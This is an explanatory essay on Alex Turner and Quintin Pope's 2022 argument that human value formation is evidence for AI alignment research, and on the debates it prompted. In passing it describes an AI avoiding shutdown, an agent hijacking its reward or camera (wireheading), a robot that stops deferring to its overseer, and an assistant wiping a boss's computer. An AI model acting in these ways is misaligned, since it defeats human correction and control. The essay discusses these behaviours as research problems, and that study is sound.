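# Humans as evidence about AI alignment: the 2022 essay by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope

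## The essay and the problem it starts from

"Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" is an essay by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope about how to research AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have and act on the goals its makers intend. It appeared on 14 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and still was when the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him.

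Turner, who posts on both sites as TurnTrout, wrote the essay using a tactic he credits to Pope ("I wrote the post, he originated the tactic"; TurnTrout, 2022). The tactic is to take whatever part of the alignment problem is causing worry and ask how humans get through it. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, placed the essay first in a sequence of about a dozen that sets out their account of human values as many learned influences on decisions. The colleagues, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, had also given feedback on the essay. LessWrong's editors featured it in August 2022, and the site's podcast released a recording on 8 August. The editor who announced the choice liked the general principles as a guide to picking research directions but was not sure about all the examples.

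The essay's thesis is that anyone who wants to know how a mind comes to care about something should start with minds that already care about things. People care about friends, dogs and sometimes diamonds, so some process must have caused them to care. Turner argues that alignment researchers should look for that process before they invent formal problems about imaginary agents.

Some definitions of alignment refer only to behavior. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the challenge in *AI alignment is a human problem* as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways humans prefer. Turner focuses on what precedes behavior, namely what a system cares about and how it came to care. In the essay, "value formation" means the process by which a mind comes to care about particular things.

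Many AI systems learn from reward. A scoring rule gives the system's actions a number, and training adjusts the system so that whatever led to high numbers becomes more likely. Turner and Pope think people learn in a partly similar way, through inborn brain systems (reward circuitry) that respond to simple events, such as a sweet taste, by strengthening the thoughts and actions that led to them. CHAI gives the example of a person whose reward center activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

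Reward is a signal, though, and it can differ from what its designer wanted. An agent that truly maximized reward, and had the power to do so, would have reason to take over whatever delivers the reward and keep the reward at its maximum. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), this hijacking, which researchers call wireheading, is correct behavior for a reward maximizer. To avoid it, a designer would like to give the agent a goal about the world itself. The essay's main example is a practice problem about how to do that.

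### The diamond maximizer

The problem comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Turner credits the article's ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the field of alignment. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the physical universe into diamond as possible. The program measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

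Nobody wants a universe of diamond, but Yudkowsky chose it as the goal because diamond can be defined in a sentence, while human values are complicated and hard to state. This avoids the difficulty of stating human values, and he removed other difficulties too. The imagined agent has unlimited computing power, its own workings are outside the world it acts on, and it never meets another agent like itself. The remaining problem is how to make a goal refer to something real. Yudkowsky reasoned that if researchers cannot do this for diamond, they probably cannot do it for anything people value. Turner once found this persuasive and saw the diamond problem as a nice simplification of the full one. By the time he wrote the essay, he considered the crisp definition of diamond a red herring.

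Even with that definition, the programmer faces two obstacles, which the companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, describes as an unknown territory and an unknown map. The territory is unknown because physics may be incomplete. A carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. The map is unknown because the agent builds its own internal model of the world, and a programmer who inspects it sees only ones and zeroes. The programmer might show the agent graphite and diamond and note which parts of the model respond, but the agent may then reorganize the model to run faster and undo that work. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part of the agent's model that represents what the goal is about, and finding it again whenever the model changes.

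Yudkowsky's worked example starts with programmers who know the physics of about 1900, in which atoms are basic objects with no parts. They build an agent whose every hypothesis about the world is a simulated universe of such atoms. Each carbon atom appears in the simulation as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. Counting diamond is now easy: count the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then chooses the action a that gives the largest value of

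Σ P(u) × D(u, a)

where u runs over the simulated universes, P(u) is the probability of u given everything the agent has observed, and D(u, a) is the diamond count in u if the agent does a.

Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A physicist would conclude that carbon atoms have parts and still want the same diamonds. The agent cannot draw that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. It has to find the simplest universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same readings. Yudkowsky guesses that this universe would contain an enormous computer, built from such atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer. It is unclear what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect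 it to make real diamonds.

Adding quantum universes to the agent's list of hypotheses does not fix the problem. Suppose the agent comes to give them a total probability of 99.9999 percent. The diamond counter searches each one for basic carbon atoms, finds none, and returns zero whatever the agent does. These universes therefore don't affect the comparison between actions, and the agent chooses based only on the remaining hypotheses, which have a total probability of one in a million. Programmers today could write the counter in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have had quantum fields for less than a century, and the next revision of physics might break the goal in the same way.

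The designer wants the agent to redefine its goal sensibly when its model of physics changes, which Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding. When he wrote the article, he knew of no candidate formula for it. Redefinition is difficult partly because it involves choices. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, and the old goal doesn't settle whether it counts toward diamond. Yudkowsky compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts of a human mind. He also says that people who despair on learning that the world is only atoms have their own ontology identification problem, since they cannot find love or persons in the new description. Yudkowsky had therefore already used humans to illustrate the difficulty, but he did not ask how most people who learn physics keep caring about their friends.

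At least one early reader, commenting on Arbital, doubted that the diamond example made anything easier. The reader argued that such a simple goal tempts researchers to write a definition directly into the agent's model of the world, which everyone already thought would not work for real values. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably use the same learning process to work out what one is under new physics. The reader agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a problem, but found the diamond example a strange way to approach it.

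### AIXI-tl and three research ideas

In the 1900 example the programmers could at least read the agent's hypotheses, but they could not do so with AIXI, the agent that Arbital treats as the standard case. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and predict what it will sense and how much reward it will get. Shorter programs start with more weight. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times as much. Observations then shift weight toward the programs that predicted well, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

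No computer could run AIXI, because the list of programs is infinite. AIXI-tl is a finite variant that uses only programs shorter than l bits that finish in less than time t. There are fewer than 2^l such programs, but that is still far too many for any real machine when l is large enough to be interesting.

Replacing "reward" with "diamond" in this design is hard because only the programs' outputs have a known meaning. A programmer can tell which bits predict the camera image but can't interpret the programs' internal workings, even if they include a perfect atom-by-atom model of the Earth. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds doesn't work either, because the easiest way to see them is to seize control of the camera. Turner takes three ideas from the article's discussion of how to overcome this difficulty.

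One approach is to search the programs, scanning their internal states for whatever represents diamond. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case to show how hard this could be. A program might predict the camera image well by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and is motivated to make the prediction. The scanner would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, and read its thoughts. Even then, the scan would succeed only if the civilization had a concept of diamond and had already worked out how much of it there was in the agent's world.

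Another idea is to allow only hypotheses written in a language that people can read. The language could still be general enough to explain any computable stream of observations, but an arbitrary program would no longer count as an explanation. Yudkowsky's admittedly unrealistic example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which influences which from one moment to the next. It makes sense to look for the cause of a picture of a diamond in such a diagram, but not in a bare program. With luck, the best explanation of the world would already contain diamond as a category, and a second program could identify it by its structure and run again after every update. If several categories fit, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its model, which is the same kind of problem as finding diamonds. The network might also turn out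 to be simulating another program that people can't read.

The last idea is about agents with too little computing power to track every atom. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and knows in principle how the two fit together. Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical account, even a purely theoretical one, of how to assign probabilities to models with at least two such levels and how to move between the levels. No one had proposed such an account. He thought this problem would matter before new physics did, because an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what quarks are made of.

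Yudkowsky presented these ideas as avenues for research, and Turner calls them reasonable attempts given the premise. But he objects to the premise, arguing that nothing in the article shows why a question about caring for diamonds should lead to AIXI-tl.

### Turner's idea of 2018

Turner had worked in the same style, and an appendix to the essay uses as its example one of his own proposals about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it, change it or shut it down. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI researchers recall introducing the concept in 2014. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that a corrigible agent follows a human overseer's instructions and does not inappropriately influence the overseer.

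Yudkowsky's harder version of the problem, in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, is to build an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers would, as unfinished and possibly containing mistakes they cannot yet see. Making the agent uncertain about its goal is not enough, because if it believes the right goal depends on what the programmers want, it may take them apart to find out and then act on the answer with full confidence.

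In the summer of 2018, Turner thought of having an AI check its own record in simulation. Before a drastic step, such as wiping its boss's computer because it feels sure the boss wants this, an AI assistant would simulate itself working for many different bosses whose wishes it knows because it made them up. It would count how often the simulated assistant reached the same point and was wrong, and would hold back if it was usually wrong. But the AI draws the simulated bosses from its own model of people, so a mistake in that model will be present in every run and the count will not reveal it. Turner acknowledged that such assumptions made him pessimistic about simple implementations.

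Looking back in 2022, Turner found four faults in the idea and in the formulation of the problem it was meant to solve. Neither the idea nor the formulation had to describe a likely or natural kind of mind. Researchers imagined that an AI corrigible in this sense would behave well, but nothing guaranteed it. The idea had never had to work in reality, so it could sound clever to Turner and still fail. He also had no concrete use in mind for a corrigible AI.

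Later formal work has answered part of this list. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves corrigibility, rather than imagining good behavior, in the off-switch game, a simplified model of an AI and a human who may turn it off. The design ranks five separate objectives, including deference to the human. One of the five extends a method for limiting side effects that Turner had developed. The first fault remains, because the proof does not show how a learning system would come to have those objectives.

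In 2018, Turner drew a little on how he would want to reason if he were the AI. He did not ask how people come to accept correction and help one another, though they are the only intelligent minds known to do so. As late as 2021, he had no detailed picture of how human values form. He thought people were hopelessly dumb and messy, a pile of complicated hacks, and that there was little to learn from them about alignment. He wanted a clean design for an AI instead. He notes that he had once needed to read an essay like this himself.

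## Why start from minds that already have values

Turner argues that a specific research question needs evidence behind it before it deserves attention, and he finds too little behind the diamond maximizer and AIXI-tl. In contrast, he notes that some people do care about diamonds, so something must have caused them to care, and researchers can look for that cause.

### Evidence for asking a question

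Turner gives a deliberately exaggerated example of how the three ideas about AIXI-tl sound to him. You tell a friend that you have lost your phone, and the friend asks whether you have checked latitude −34.44006, longitude −64.61333. The friend chose this spot in central Argentina because it seemed promising and is on land.

Choosing one of n equally likely candidates takes log2(n) bits of evidence, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Coordinates with five decimal places pick out about one square meter, and the Earth's surface has about 510 trillion square meters, so singling out the friend's suggestion takes about 49 bits. Knowing that the phone is not in the sea provides fewer than two of those bits.

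The reasoning is Yudkowsky's own. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, he imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass because he could have done it. Singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, and the detective has none. Yudkowsky objects even if the detective only wants his colleagues to think about Snodgrass, because people look for confirmation of ideas they have in mind. If a witness then reports a brown-haired killer and Snodgrass has brown hair, the police will feel they have caught him, although much of the town has brown hair too.

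He also imagines a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond. It takes 27 bits of evidence to narrow the boxes down to ten, and only 4 more to pick the right one with better than even odds. So most of the evidence is needed just to find the few answers worth considering.

Turner asks what evidence leads a researcher to think about diamond maximization, AIXI and utility functions (rules that give each possible outcome a number). He grants that there is some evidence. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, and an agent with a utility function can't be exploited this way. But he doesn't think the evidence is nearly enough to single out three such specific ideas.

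He makes the same charge against cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a formal game between a person and a robot. Both players get the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot must infer this from the person's actions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot is corrigible in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person, who will allow the action only if it is good, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot prefers to leave the decision to the person.

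*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind this kind of result: the players play only once, the person is rational, and getting the person's feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Small changes to them can make the robot non-corrigible. In the example above, if the person makes the wrong decision half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by acting at once. The same happens if the person is always right but asking reduces the payoff by 5.

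Turner objects to how much a researcher must assume before asking whether CIRL solves corrigibility: that something like corrigibility is achievable, that it is good for an AI to have, that it is good in much the same way as helping people, and that CIRL is the formalism to study. Turner would start with the fact that people sometimes help each other, and ask why they do.

The arithmetic works better for choosing a murder suspect than for choosing a research question, because nobody has a list of equally likely questions. Turner also doesn't estimate how many bits are missing. He accepts that a question can be worth asking even if its premise turns out to be wrong. By working through the idea of scanning programs for atoms of diamond, researchers learned that the scan fails once the agent adopts a physics without basic atoms. He thinks such guesses can be productive as long as researchers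 remember that they are guesses. His first step is therefore an argument about what to try first, and it doesn't show that formal work is a waste of time.

### A cause that must exist

When Turner faces a confusing problem, he often looks first for something in the world that has already solved it. If a person cares about diamonds, their genes and experiences made them care through some series of events in the brain. Nobody has a full account of those events, but there must be one, and it would include which reward circuitry was active and how often, how precisely it had to respond, and which concepts the person had to learn first. There may be no such account for AIXI-tl, because nobody knows whether any version of it would care about diamonds. Turner also expects the first AI systems with general human-level ability to form values more as people do than as AIXI-tl would.

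The essay illustrates the point with a story about an alien visitor, who says that its people dealt with the alignment problem long ago. They never learned to read a trained mind's model of the world, but they didn't need to. They built computers out of protein and trained them with something like deep reinforcement learning, perhaps using crude reward signals such as a circuit that responds to a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers even ended up with your values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for greater intelligence or for other designs. Before leaving, it invites you to examine a few billion of the computers, which stand for human brains.

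Turner thinks many alignment researchers who heard this should make finding out what the aliens did their top priority. In the story, minds with values like ours are physically possible and someone can train them in practice, but we don't know how the training worked or how far it would scale. The detail about crude rewards is Turner's own hypothesis, which the existence of people doesn't confirm. He explains in a footnote that he wrote the alien to express what he believed about how human values form.

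The aliens also seem to have chosen the values they wanted, whereas evolution did not choose human values. Turner mentions this difference but considers it irrelevant, because people with human values exist either way. It matters more to an engineer, who needs a process that produces values chosen in advance. People are evidence only of a process that produces some set of values, since whatever values humans ended up with would count as human values.

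Human caring must have an explanation, but researchers may not be able to find it, and it may not help them build an aligned AI. The guarantee that an explanation exists means little, because it applies equally to cruelty or a taste for gambling. In the essay's summary, Turner writes of "guaranteed-to-exist alignment insights", which would require the explanation not only to exist but also to be discoverable and useful for building an aligned AI.

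Turner accepts that the explanation may be hard to find. If human values depend on many interacting parts, he says, researchers might do better to design and study simpler agents. He thinks the evidence for such complexity is surprisingly weak in light of deep learning. He wants to revisit the question after each major advance, such as the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as their makers add data and computing power.

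A commenter on LessWrong had never seen a step-by-step mechanistic explanation of anything in human psychology and asked for an example. Turner outlined one in which people are nice because reward circuits A, B and C strengthened certain habits of thought, and experiences D, E and F lead most children to form those habits. He admitted he could fill in only parts of it.

An explanation of human values might also turn out not to help with building AI. Turner replies that if human values depend on some special feature of the brain, that would be important to know, though I think it would mainly be a warning. Pope was more hopeful. Picking the most caring of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2^10 is 1,024. If the underlying causes of caring couldn't produce more of it, he argued, people would hardly differ in how much they care. But these differences don't show how much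 more caring those causes could produce, or whether they would work in a far more powerful AI.

### Diamonds, dogs and wireheading

The commenter Rudi C knew of nobody who values diamonds for their chemical makeup. In Rudi C's view, monopolists and deceptive advertisers turned diamonds into a symbol of wealth, so the example shows how outsiders can manipulate people's desires. Turner replied that he had introspected and found that he weakly wanted to acquire diamonds. He had claimed only that this desire had an explanation, not that it was inborn. Another reader thought diamonds were a poor example but that the argument would work equally well with friends, dogs or nature.

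That reply saves the general argument, but Rudi C's objection still limits what the diamond example can show. A diamond maximizer has to want carbon atoms in a particular arrangement and reject even a perfect imitation, whereas someone who wants a diamond for status would accept an imitation if nobody could tell.

The commenter tailcalled doubted that researchers needed people as a guide. In tailcalled's view, an AI that plans with a model of the world needs almost nothing extra to value real objects and avoid wireheading, two of the abilities in question. Such an AI can choose the plan with the highest expected number of diamonds in the world, according to its model. A wireheading agent instead chooses the plan that will lead to the highest estimate of that number based on what its sensors show. Suppose one plan makes three diamonds and another covers the camera with a photograph of a hundred.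 The wireheading agent chooses the photograph because its sensors will then show a hundred diamonds. The other agent makes the three real diamonds because its model predicts that the photograph will not create any. One reader had come across the idea in Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2010).

A thought experiment from the same discussion suggests that people can choose in this way too. One button makes your dog sad but leaves you believing it is happy, and another makes the dog happy but leaves you believing it is sad. Someone who cares about the dog presses the second button. The commenter who proposed it objected that you would still be acting on your present estimate of the dog's future happiness rather than on the happiness itself. Tailcalled's agent also acts on a present estimate, and that is enough to keep it from covering its own camera.

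The method works only if someone can supply V. When another reader challenged this, tailcalled conceded that nobody knows how to write an accurate model of the universe with a function that counts the diamonds in it, even with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky started from this difficulty. People come to care about dogs and friends without anyone writing such a function for them, so Turner's question about how they do it remains.

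### Formal models as stand-ins

Chris Leong thought Turner had misapplied the idea of privileging a hypothesis. He didn't think it absurd that a technique for keeping AIXI-tl interested in diamonds when its physics changes could be adapted to other kinds of AI. Turner asked what evidence supported this, and what had led anyone to the problem. Leong replied that it is clear how a change in an agent's picture of the world could break its goal, and that researchers sometimes just need some formal model to play around with.

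Leo Gao agreed with Turner that the brain is worth studying but defended CIRL and ontology identification. Gao thought that other lines of reasoning about alignment lead naturally to both as subproblems, which would supply the evidence Turner found missing. Gao wrote that nobody expects a real AI to look like AIXI-tl, which is a stand-in, like the Turing machine in computational complexity theory. Computer scientists learn a great deal from Turing machines even though no real computer has unlimited memory.

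The comparison is a good one, but the case for using Turing machines rests on a proof. Computer scientists have shown that a Turing machine can imitate an ordinary computer without slowing down too much, so results about which problems are practical to solve apply to both. No comparable proof connects AIXI-tl with the neural networks that companies train. Turner made a similar point in his reply to Gao, asking how anyone knew that the substitution was harmless and whether the problem even had a compact solution in AIXI's terms.

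Gao expected Turner to say that people solve the problem and don't fit the formal model. Gao thought people do fit the model, as the easy case. Alignment researchers want an airtight solution, while humans use the crudest one that works often enough. If the human solution also worked for advanced AI, that would be like scanning AIXI-tl's programs for the concept of diamond and finding that the simplest scan succeeds.

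Turner asked how Gao knew that the human solution was crude, and he was not sure that "airtight" was a useful standard. He also doubted the comparison with scanning. He argued that human genes do not build a circuit that searches the brain for thoughts about diamonds and rewards them, so people must come to care about diamonds in some other way. Neither of them could describe the human mechanism in detail, so they could not settle whether it is crude.

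Gao and Turner also disagreed about which part of the problem is hard. Gao ranked this kind of difficulty somewhere between third and tenth among the most urgent alignment problems. Turner expected trained agents to care about some part of reality by default, and thought the hard part was getting them to care about the particular things their makers choose.

Another reader suggested testing formal models by asking whether they can represent human beings. This reader often found that the models could not. In particular, they could not represent agents that have human abilities but deceive each other as rarely as people do.

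After more discussion with Gao, Turner added a note to the essay. He wrote that there might be valid reasons to study ontology identification for AIXI-tl, but that he objected to how the Arbital article jumped to it without giving enough evidence. He still found ontology identification unattractive for other reasons, but he did not intend the essay as a case against it. This narrows the first step considerably, because Turner had said in the summary that many research directions lack strong evidence, and in the note he defends that criticism only against one article's reasoning. The note does not affect the second step, and in it Turner calls the evidence from humans the main point.

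### Nuclear energy and the flight of birds

Ege Erdil read the essay twice, was still unsure of its point, and asked for a summary in 100 words or fewer. If the title was the summary, Erdil wrote, it was like saying that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy. That is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to extract it. Advice to study nuclear forces closely, and to look again after each discovery in physics, would not help an engineer. Turner's plan to revisit human values after each new insight is open to the same criticism.

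A reader named Ulisse replied that people have tried hard to harness nuclear forces, while alignment researchers have made no comparable effort to study humans. Ulisse thought most of them list the ways AI differs from people and stop there. Turner had a similar impression of his colleagues, but tailcalled suspected that more of them had considered human mechanisms than their published work suggests, and had decided that these would not work in AI. Even if Ulisse is right about the neglect, that does not answer Erdil's request for a method, for which Ulisse could only point to forthcoming posts on shard theory.

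Ulisse added that planes don't fly like birds, but people studied birds to build planes. Pope also wrote that the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds to build a flying machine. According to another comment in the thread, there is some controversy over what the brothers could infer from studying birds.

The dispute is about wing-warping, the Wrights' method of keeping an aircraft level by twisting its wingtips in opposite directions. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, describes how the origin of the idea became a legal issue in 1909, when the brothers sued the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss over their patent. The best evidence that the idea came from birds is a letter from the spring of 1900, in which Wilbur Wright told the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover from a gust by twisting their wingtips. Years later, Orville could think of nothing original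 that they had learned from birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, because you notice certain things only once you know the trick.

Wilbur discovered by accident how to build the twist into a machine. As Callander tells it, he was chatting with a customer in the brothers' bicycle shop, idly twisting the box from an inner tube, when he noticed it making the movement he wanted. *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress exhibition, dates this to 1899. The brothers then ran wires through pulleys to the wingtips of a kite so they could twist its wings as they had seen birds do.

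The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider using the German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal's tables of lift and drag, but it produced much less lift than they had calculated. They built a wind tunnel to test model wings and concluded that the tables were wrong. They still used birds as a standard of comparison. In a 1905 letter to Octave Chanute, Wilbur saw little hope of making their machines much more efficient, but wrote that the brothers would revise their views if someone could prove that birds did much better.

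This history gives Turner some support. Birds showed that flight was possible, and they probably drew Wilbur Wright's attention to active control of balance. But the brothers also needed kites and a wind tunnel, which are simplified models of the kind Gao was defending.

AI researchers have also borrowed directly from the brain, a closer parallel than birds and planes. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system was partly modeled on findings that the brain rehearses past experiences and learns with the help of dopamine. By about 2020, many researchers had turned away from such borrowing and accepted computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods outperform others as computing power grows.

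The dopamine finding fits Orville's remark about the magician. Computer scientists had already developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program uses the errors in its reward predictions to improve them. Researchers who knew this algorithm then recognized the same kind of error signal in the activity of some dopamine neurons.

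## Does what is true of human learning carry over to AI?

The essay depends on the premise that the first general AI will form its values by learning from experience, as a person does within a lifetime, and not as AIXI-tl would. The parallel between dopamine and temporal-difference learning supports this premise. If the premise is wrong, researchers could work out exactly how people come to love their dogs and still not know how to make an AI care about anything.

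### How similar the learning is

On AXRP, Pope defended the premise by pointing out how much brains and AI systems have turned out to share. He said a brain learns mostly by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next, and a smaller amount of learning from reward directs what it has learned toward useful ends. AI companies build language models in much the same way, by training a network to predict a huge amount of text and then directing it with a little reward-based training. A brain gets reward throughout life, whereas companies usually added it at the end, but Pope thought this difference was shrinking. He cited *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which describes a way to mix feedback into the prediction stage.

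Pope also had a reason to copy human learning on purpose. Suppose you want to reproduce a painting but don't know which of its features matter. A photograph will match the colors better than a second painter could, but if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, only the painter's copy will have any of it. Pope thinks human values are like this, because nobody can list everything an AI would need to respect. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that getting a good camera is much easier than learning to paint. Pope answered that the analogy fails there, because deep learning corresponds to the painter and nobody has a working camera.

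Human learning and AI learning resemble each other, but only broadly. Pope listed influences on human learning that are neither prediction nor reward, such as the distances between brain regions and infants' tendency to look at face-like shapes. An AI will have no counterpart to these unless somebody builds one.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, doubts that language models learn as people do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that these models get almost all their abilities from imitation (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A model learns to predict the next word a person would write, and then it writes that word. A brain can't turn predictions into actions this directly, because predicting what a friend will say involves incoming sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to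 convert one into the other.

If Byrnes is right, today's models behave decently because they imitate mostly decent people, which is not how a child becomes kind. One reader objected that companies now use much more reward-based training than when the papers Byrnes cites came out. Byrnes was still defending his view in July 2026. He worries more about a future AI that learns by reward and planning, as brains do. Turner's premise would hold for such an AI, but Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless its makers also give it something like human social instincts.

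### Evolution and the single lifetime

Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. In a well-known argument, Yudkowsky and others conclude from this that training a mind hard toward one goal does not make it want that goal, and that AI developers should expect the same failure.

Turner and Pope think AI training should be compared with learning within one person's lifetime, not with evolution. Evolution changes genes over many generations, and the genes set up a brain's reward circuitry and its way of learning. The brain then forms its values within one lifetime. Evolution cannot correct a value inside a living brain, whereas a developer's training adjusts the AI's network directly, many times over.

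Evolution works differently, as Pope (2023) describes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Evolution keeps only a slight change in which traits are common.

Pope argues that to recreate this, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it a goal that leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. One reader has asked whether companies come close to this when they train models to reason at great length about hard problems.

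The critical *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* says Pope's position is that evolution doesn't support anyone's argument. This modest result removes a reason for pessimism without supplying one for optimism. A similar mismatch between rewards and values appears within a single lifetime. A person's reward circuitry may respond to sugar and smiling faces, yet the person may grow up to care about fair trials for strangers. One supporter of the essay saw this as good news, since most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward if it killed someone they loved. But a developer who wants particular values still has to know which rewards lead to them.

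### What genes can specify

Turner's view that learning builds most values rests partly on an argument he had published a week earlier, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose you want an AI to value trees. It will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training you can't know which circuits will hold the concept or in what form, so you can't write a program in advance that measures how many trees the AI believes there are.

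According to Turner, the genome is in the same position with respect to the brain. He thinks the cortex starts out largely random, so where each person's concept of death forms, and in what form, can't be predicted from their genes. Genes therefore can't hardwire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. The same goes for thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner. Nor can genes specify how a person who learns that animals consist of cells fits this into what they already believed about animals.

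Genes can wire up the senses, because the nerve cells behind the eye grow in predictable places. For example, a circuit connected to those cells could detect cute faces and release reward. Turner concludes that human values must grow out of fairly simple inborn circuitry. This matters for the diamond maximizer, because it would mean that people come to care about real things without a genetic solution to ontology identification.

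Turner allows that evolution may instead have found a way to locate concepts in a trained brain, which AI researchers may or may not be able to copy. He considered whether a concept such as "person" might always form in the same place relative to the brain's visual areas. But people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about other people, even though a circuit that checked that place would miss the concept in their brains.

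Turner first gave a 4 percent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He raised this to 8 percent after talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 percent in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

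An experiment that Pope described on AXRP suggests that three percent is too low. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a chemical that mimics severe salt deficiency, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and Byrnes think that rats are born with a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, and that over a rat's life this circuit becomes linked to whatever the rat knows about where salt comes from. They think other inborn circuitry makes those sources attractive when the rat's body runs short of salt.

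No gene had to specify a sprayer, because an inborn circuit can apparently gain access to a learned concept if the concept helps predict something the circuit senses directly. A critic of Turner's argument made a more general version of this point, noting that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers old fear responses in the body. Turner replied that whether genes have this kind of access was the question at issue. The rats show that there is a way around the obstacle, but not that it works for an idea as abstract as death.

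The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that genes can build a brain without scanning the finished product, as they do hearts and spines, because natural selection keeps the versions that work. He thought Turner and Pope had revived something close to the blank slate, the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience, and he cited a large body of twin research against it.

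This research measures heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 analysis pooled 2,748 papers covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49 percent across 17,804 traits. Miller put the figure for political values at about 40 percent and listed religious and moral values among the heritable traits. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood, and one study of children found that it rose for helpful behavior between the ages of two and seven. Miller argued that if genes only set up crude rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

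Pope was surprised by the charge, because his rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in values. His claim was about how genes influence values. Someone whose reward circuitry responds strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up loving ice cream, though no gene refers to ice cream. Genes that make awe more rewarding might make a person more likely to become religious. Byrnes, also replying to Miller, offered an explanation for the rise with age. A girl may have reward circuitry that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she can't adopt them until she encounters them, which may not be until adulthood.

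Miller's figures are consistent with both accounts, because identical twins would resemble each other whether a gene wired in a political opinion or only made order and obedience feel more pleasant. They do make it harder to dismiss the inborn part as a minor detail, since small genetic differences in how brains develop and learn evidently lead to different values. A developer who wants to copy human learning would have to get these inborn settings right. Byrnes guessed that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

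### Kindness toward the powerless

Tailcalled raised another difficulty in the comments on the essay. People mostly deal with others of roughly equal power, and they treat animals, which are much weaker, far worse. Tailcalled would not expect good behavior from someone who had held total power all their life and learned to settle every conflict by destroying the opposition. An AI would be in that position if it became far more powerful than people.

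Other readers pointed to exceptions. Parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and many people are devoted to their pets. One vegan wrote that they gave animals the same moral weight as human children, and suspected that this came from parental instincts. The vegan added that researchers need to make only one artificial mind kind, not a whole civilization, so they can study the people who are already kind to the weak.

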